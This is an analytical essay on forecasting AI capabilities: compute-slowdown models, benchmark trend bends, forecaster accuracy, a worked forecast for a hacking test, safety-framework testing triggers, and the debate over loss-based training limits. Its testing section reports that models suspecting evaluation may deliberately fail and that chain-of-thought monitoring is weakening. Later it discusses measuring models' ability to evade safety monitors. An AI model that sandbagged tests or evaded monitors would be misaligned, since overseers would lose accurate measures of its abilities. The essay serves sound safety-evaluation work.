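Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will continue, and developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to time horizons:

1. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and so partly on its algorithms.
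2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find.
3. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the horizon grew at constant rates.
4. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute for research and training.

If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon therefore takes twice as long to double. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Using those projections, Whitfill and colleagues expected a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the projected delay was seven years.

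Those dates already look too late. If a working month is 170 hours, a horizon of 27 hours has to double about 2.7 times to reach one month. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take just under ten months, so AI models would reach a one-month horizon before the projected slowdown begins. Even if compute's growth rate halved immediately, the forecasting model implies a delay of only about another ten months.

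The proportional relationship is more doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. But in the model, the horizon's growth can speed up only if compute growth does, and the model assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits progress. If AI systems are now doing useful research, progress could continue to speed up while compute growth slows, although the slowdown would still hold progress back if those systems need large experiments to test their ideas.

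### When the trend bends

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1, because only 17 models set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

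Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and RL, but the interval for the bend ends in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The method may have placed the bend too early because it fits two lines that must meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in scores, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allows for a jump. On three of its four measures, this approach predicted later scores best, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the current rate of improvement remains uncertain.

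Apparent bends also often arise by chance. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data and found that it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. A newly detected bend is therefore a reason to look for a cause before changing a forecast.

The trend held well after its slope changed. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, and a rise of 15.5 points a year predicts 162.7 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, according to later figures from Epoch AI. The error is this small partly by luck, since each score is uncertain by about three points.

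METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 suggests another acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

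METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Anthropic redacted some evidence to avoid helping competitors, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter.

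nostalgebraist's alternative explanation is that Anthropic received the boost from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance had doubled the rate again on top of RL, one would expect a developer to be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate has doubled once. The ECI scores up to June 2026 are consistent with this, because they show no second bend in the industry's trend.

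The main reply is that public scores leave out Anthropic's strongest models. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that including recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the internal models don't rule out a late boost from RL, which could also have raised the rate permanently.

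METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, so the two sides disagree less about what started the acceleration than about what sustains it. More data should help settle this, because Anthropic's rate should level off at about twice the old one if RL caused a single change, but keep rising as the models improve if AI assistance is the main cause. A forecaster who extends the current line is assuming a single change, and will predict too little progress if AI assistance is the main cause.

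The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that the time horizon would stop growing tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a large share of compute. The horizon was still growing at that rate in November 2026, but the prediction could come true in 2027.

### How well people have done

Human forecasters can allow for things that a fitted line ignores, such as a new training method, but most have still underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

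This ranking is a reason to take company leaders' forecasts more seriously than their interest in optimism would suggest, but it is weaker evidence that they forecast well in general. The questions all covered the same 18 months, in which AI progress was fast, so anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have scored well, though they would have ranked last in a slow period.

Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. An earlier post by Todd suggests how a forecaster could make this mistake. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.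 Extrapolating the total would therefore have given too low a forecast even if each company had kept growing at the same rate. The best ECI score can also start rising faster when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was further off. Todd was more optimistic than most and predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The mistake was serious, though much more ordinary than the 62-point gap suggests, because scores follow an S-curve. On a benchmark as steep as the invented one above, going from 32% to 94% takes 0.88 units of ability, or about 19 months of progress at the average rate.

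### Wrong about pace, or about kind?

The forecasters all expected FrontierMath scores and revenue to rise, but they misjudged how fast. The record contains few cases where a model did something that nobody had considered, because forecasters can be scored only on questions that somebody thought to ask. Todd's results therefore can't show how often people fail to imagine a new ability.

Forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress can also be surprised by which abilities appear. Someone who expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 would have had little reason to prepare for AI that solves famous open problems that year. They could easily have imagined the ability but expected it in 2028 or later. This probably explains part of the surprise at OpenAI's mathematical results. Forecasters can reduce such surprises by asking what a model could do if progress came two years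 early.

Even someone who correctly predicted the 94% score on FrontierMath would have needed a separate argument that the same model could find proofs nobody had found before, because the benchmark's problems have known answers.

### Dating a new ability from a trend

A date trend is most useful for forecasting a new ability when the forecaster can name a task that requires it and estimate how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose that finding and exploiting a flaw in some well-defended system takes an expert 100 hours. If models can complete half of 27-hour tasks in November 2026, and that task length doubles every 3.6 months, they would complete half of 100-hour tasks about seven months later, in June 2027.

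But the general trend may not apply to hacking. Models can already do the task if their horizon for hacking is four times as long as for software tasks in general, but they will need about 14 months if it is a quarter as long. The forecaster can narrow this range by measuring the horizon on shorter hacking tasks, which current models can sometimes complete.

Forecasters should also be careful about raising a forecast because of new hardware. The trend already includes the usual gains from better hardware, because developers kept moving to faster chips and larger clusters throughout the period it covers. An upgrade from Blackwell to Rubin justifies a forecast above the trend only if the training run will grow by more than such runs normally do. Even then, the trend alone can't show how much the extra compute will add, because algorithms and post-training improved while compute grew.

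A trend gives no date for an ability that nobody has connected to a task, and an accurate forecast of general ability can miss the most important change. In the first half of 2026, the ECI trend predicted the best score to within a fraction of a point. In the same months, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which showed a sudden jump in hacking ability. Someone who knew the June score in advance could not have inferred from it that hacking would improve so much more than everything else.

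## Combining the estimates into a forecast and deciding when to test

A forecaster must combine several estimates, which rarely agree, into one probability. A developer can use that probability to decide which tests to build and how often to run them. It cannot replace the tests, because even a good forecast will often be wrong about a single run.

### A worked forecast

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. A developer plans a model with twice the training compute of its predecessor and pretraining methods that are twice as efficient, which together give it four times the effective compute. The task is to break into a test copy of a company network within four hours. The predecessor succeeded in 20 of 2,000 attempts, or 1%. The question is whether the developer's next flagship model will succeed in at least 5% of 2,000 attempts, with the same tools, by a fixed date. At a 5% success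 rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once, compared with about 40% using the predecessor.

The forecaster gives the run a 0.7 chance of reaching the planned scale by the date, since the developer might delay it or use the chips for something else. If it does, the chance of crossing the threshold is 0.4. If it doesn't, a smaller model with better post-training might still cross, and the forecaster puts that chance at 0.1. The forecast is

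0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31

The 0.4 is an average of three methods.

| Method | Predicted pass rate | Chance of at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in general ability over time | 3.0% | 17% |
| Pass rate extrapolated over compute | 4.8% | 47% |
| The same, with the new post-training | 5.7% | 62% |

In the first method, the forecaster assumes that a fourfold rise in effective compute takes about six months, and moves the pass rate up an S-curve by six months of average progress. In the second, the forecaster assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so a fourfold rise reduces it from 4.61 to 3.03. For the third, the developer gave the predecessor the post-training planned for the new model, which raised the predecessor's pass rate to 1.3%, and the forecaster extrapolated from that rate.

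To convert pass rates into probabilities, the forecaster assumes that the error in the negative logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 15% of the predicted value. Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts on the Pythia models were off by about 10%, and the forecaster uses 15% to allow for a changed training recipe. The three probabilities average 0.42, rounded to 0.4.

This input affects the forecast most. Changing it by 0.1 moves the forecast by 0.07, while the same change in either of the other two inputs moves it by 0.03. It is also the least certain. Using only the first method to estimate it gives a forecast of 0.15, and using only the third gives 0.46. By comparison, varying the chance of reaching full scale from 0.5 to 0.9 gives forecasts from 0.25 to 0.37.

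Running more attempts on the predecessor is an easy way to reduce some of this uncertainty. Twenty successes in 2,000 attempts are compatible with a true pass rate from 0.6% to 1.5%, and across that range the second method predicts between 3.4% and 6.3% for the new model. With 200 successes in 20,000 attempts, the prediction would narrow to between 4.4% and 5.3%. The extra attempts would therefore improve the forecast more than further research into the developer's chip orders.

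The forecaster should publish the range from 0.15 to 0.46 along with the 0.31, because a developer that would build an expensive test at 0.4 but not at 0.2 needs to know that the methods disagree about whether to build it. Even if the three methods had agreed, that would have been weaker evidence than it looked, since they all start from the same 2,000 attempts.

### Scoring the result

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.31 scores (1 − 0.31)² ≈ 0.48 if the model crosses the threshold and 0.31² ≈ 0.10 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 in either case.

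A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the forecast of 0.31 is exactly right and a rival forecasts 0.15. The rival will get the better score whenever the ability fails to appear, which is 69% of the time. On average the rival's score is worse by only 0.026, and distinguishing that difference clearly from chance would take about 130 independent questions of this kind. No developer trains that many flagship models, so forecasters have to ask about many tasks per model, but results on related tasks are far from independent.

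Scoring the parts separately helps show which step needs work. If the run reaches full scale and the model fails the task, the forecast of scale scores 0.09 and the forecast of ability scores 0.16. If the developer cancels the run, the forecast of scale scores 0.49 and the forecast of ability isn't tested. A forecaster who recorded only the combined forecast of 0.31 would get the same score in both cases.

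### Whether any new ability will appear

People often ask the vaguer question of whether the next run will produce any new ability. The answer can be "probably" even if each particular ability is unlikely. If there are 50 candidate abilities, each with an independent 3% chance of appearing, there is a 78% chance that at least one will appear.

Past surprises give another estimate. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments and says "we are sometimes surprised by their results". This implies a rate above zero but doesn't tell us how high it is. Suppose outside judges examined eight earlier upgrades of about this size and found that in three of them, the new model had an important ability to which forecasters had given less than a 10% chance. A standard rule for small samples adds one case with a surprise and one without, which gives a chance of (3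 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.40, for the next upgrade. For a sixteenfold increase, equivalent to two such upgrades, the chance of at least one surprise would be 1 − 0.6², or 0.64.

Eight cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 76%. The count also depends on the judges, who will easily find something that looks surprising if they already know what a model can do. Requiring a forecast made beforehand reduces this problem but excludes abilities nobody thought to forecast, and the question is mostly about those.

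A developer can still use the vague forecast to decide how much time to set aside for open-ended exploration of the finished model. The forecast for a named task helps the developer decide which tests to build.

### Updating during the run

Once the developer has clearly committed the chips and the run is on course for full scale, the forecast should rise from 0.31 to about 0.4. The next evidence is the loss, where even small deviations from the predicted curve can matter a great deal. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a twentyfold increase in compute around 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.027, so a final loss 0.01 below the curve would be equivalent to roughly tripling the compute. In the example, the run would then have about 12 times the predecessor's effective compute instead of four, and the second method would predict a pass rate of 11%.

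Before making such a large change, the forecaster should check that the deviation is bigger than the usual difference between runs with different random seeds, and that it appears on several kinds of text, not just one that the developer has added more of. Early losses also need a fair comparison, because a checkpoint from partway through a run usually has a higher loss than a finished model that used the same compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further.

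Checkpoints give more direct evidence about the task. A quarter of the way through, the example run has used as much effective compute as its predecessor's entire run. After the same post-training, a checkpoint from that point should pass about 1% of attempts, and one from halfway should pass about 2.4%. The post-training is essential because a model fresh from pretraining can hardly use tools and would probably score zero however much it knew. Shortened post-training is enough if the developer also applies it to the predecessor for comparison.

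Suppose earlier runs suggest that 60% of models that end above the threshold pass at least 3% of attempts at the halfway point, while only 20% of other models do. If the new model reaches 3% by then, its odds of crossing the threshold triple from 2 : 3 to 2 : 1, and the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.67. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 0.25. These percentages are invented, and a developer with only three or four earlier runs would have to guess them.

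Some results are reason to discard the forecast rather than adjust it. If a checkpoint halfway through training already succeeds on 5% of attempts, the question is practically settled and the developer should begin full testing. If a checkpoint's pass rate rises from 1% to 10% after a handful of demonstrations, the model probably has the ability already, and an attacker may need only better prompts to use it. A new training recipe invalidates estimates based on the old one. And if the pass rate rises much faster between two checkpoints than the fitted curve allows, the curve is wrong and the forecaster should stop using it, even if the latest score is still low.

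A low score early in the run is weaker evidence. In small models, attention patterns sometimes form within a span of 1% of the training run, so a score of zero at one checkpoint doesn't rule out a late rise.

### When developers test

Developers state in their published safety frameworks when they will test models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that these frameworks specify the capabilities of concern in advance and link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

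Several early frameworks set numerical triggers for testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during a run. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment at a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Developers revise these documents often, so a forecaster has to look up the version in force when the run takes place.

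The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the developers that sign it choose their own trigger points for lighter tests. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model. Developers must also complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the EU market. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

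In the example, OpenAI's 2023 rule would have required tests halfway through the run and at the end, while Anthropic's 2024 rule would have required them only at the end. Google DeepMind's compute trigger would not have applied, though its time trigger probably would have.

The gap between tests determines how low the alarm level has to be. If the developer tests at every doubling and the pass rate follows the second method's curve, a model that scores 2.5% at one test could reach 5% by the next, so the developer should act at 2.5%. If it tests only at every fourfold increase, it should act at 1.1%, which is barely above the predecessor's 1%. The alarm level has to be lower still if the curve is uncertain.

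Compute triggers alone would miss improvements made after pretraining. A developer can add RL, or someone can build better tools for a model whose parameters haven't changed, and either may raise the pass rate above the threshold with almost no extra training compute. Time triggers cover these cases. A capability trigger can start testing sooner than a compute or time trigger. For example, the developer could automatically run a small set of hacking exercises on every new checkpoint and start the full tests when the score passes a set level.

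### Tests that miss an ability

How much a negative result should lower the forecast depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose a test detects the hacking ability 80% of the time when the model has it, and never gives a false alarm. Starting from a forecast of 0.31, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.08. If the test detects the ability only 50% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.18.

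Weak elicitation is the most common reason that tests miss a capability. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would score 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with the best published methods than with a simple set of tools. A tester who used only simple tools could easily conclude that a model was below a threshold when determined users would soon get it past that threshold.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes how staff acted as attackers before the release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuning it for biological, chemical and hacking tasks. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level. This is much better evidence than poor test results from the ordinary model, because few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's, but it applies only to the methods available at the time.

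Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently or deliberately fail. Testers can look for this by reading a model's chain of thought, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on that method less and less. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, are better at controlling what they write, and can do more without writing any reasoning. The last change comes from better pretraining, so the models most likely to have new abilities are also the ones whose failures are hardest to interpret. Fine-tuning on a few examples can help expose a model that is holding back.

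Tests can also become too easy. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by showing an upper bound on a model's risk. A hard exam provides that bound only if the model fails it, so developers can't get one from exams once a model passes all those available. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. Another option is threat simulation, the Frontier Model Forum's term for having novices attempt a realistic sequence of steps with and without the model. Testers then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate, which reflects the danger more directly than any exam score.

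### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

If forecasts and tests can both miss a new ability, developers could instead agree to stop at a certain level of general capability, whatever abilities it brings. Pachocki proposed this in November 2026, with pretraining loss as the main measure. The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit to not crossing a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

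Pachocki reasons that surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, so falling loss is a warning even when nobody knows which ability to test for. A loss limit also reflects better algorithms, which a FLOP limit would not. Pachocki also expects models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 to recognise more often that they are being tested. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, OpenAI could reach it in about five months at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain measured, so the milestone might have to be ready very soon.

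Pachocki acknowledged several problems, including that losses are hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this distortion. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy and that Pachocki's post was not yet a specific proposal.

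### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them.

The first is that loss doesn't measure the capabilities that RL adds. A loss limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

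This objection is correct, but it shows only that a loss limit is incomplete. Based on the gains of open-weight models at equal loss, Ivanov estimates that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving the speed would give people considerably more time to build better monitors. The limit could slow leading developers less, because they would move staff and chips to post-training once it closed off pretraining.

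Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and avoid the limit with almost no downside. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its score. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch obvious cheating by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to bring out anything hidden. But they admit that some cases would be unclear, such as when a developer changes the training objective for good reasons.

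The third objection, about safety, is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a limit that made models less trustworthy could do harm even if it slowed progress. Its strength depends on how much more RL developers would do under a limit, since they already have strong commercial reasons to do as much as they can.

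Larsen and colleagues also argue that developers would go on finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, without using them in a large run. When the limit was lifted, the next model could improve by several ordinary upgrades at once. Forecasts based on the developer's most recent models would then be far too low, just when an unexpected ability was most likely. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised the same concern. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect the benefit of the delay to outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards.

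### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add three measures, which Faisal lists as the finished model's general capability (such as its ECI score), its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Kaplan also connects the measures to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training a record-setting model before using it for AI research.

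These measures cover o3's gains, which loss missed, and the test of evading monitors addresses a danger that neither loss nor a general index would show. But a developer can lower its model's ECI score by eliciting the model's abilities poorly, which is at least as easy as making its loss worse. Anthropic's version of the index also relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are hard to compare with those Epoch AI publishes. And an index built from existing benchmarks may barely move when an ability appears that none of them tests.

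Another difference is that developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, but they can only measure the finished model's capability after paying for most of the run. Loss therefore seems better suited to triggering tests than to deciding when to stop. A developer could agree to post-train and test a checkpoint each time the loss fell by 0.01, and use Kaplan's measures to decide whether to continue. Gaming would matter less, because time triggers would still apply, and developers would have less reason to replace pretraining with RL.

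Another approach would limit the computing that companies use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing, classify it by purpose, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking them. In their illustration, the limit reduces the share for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. This would slow both the discovery of algorithms and the training of models, although a company that ended the arrangement could quickly move its chips back. Even without a limit, the published shares would help forecasters, who now have to guess how much of a new cluster will go into research and training.
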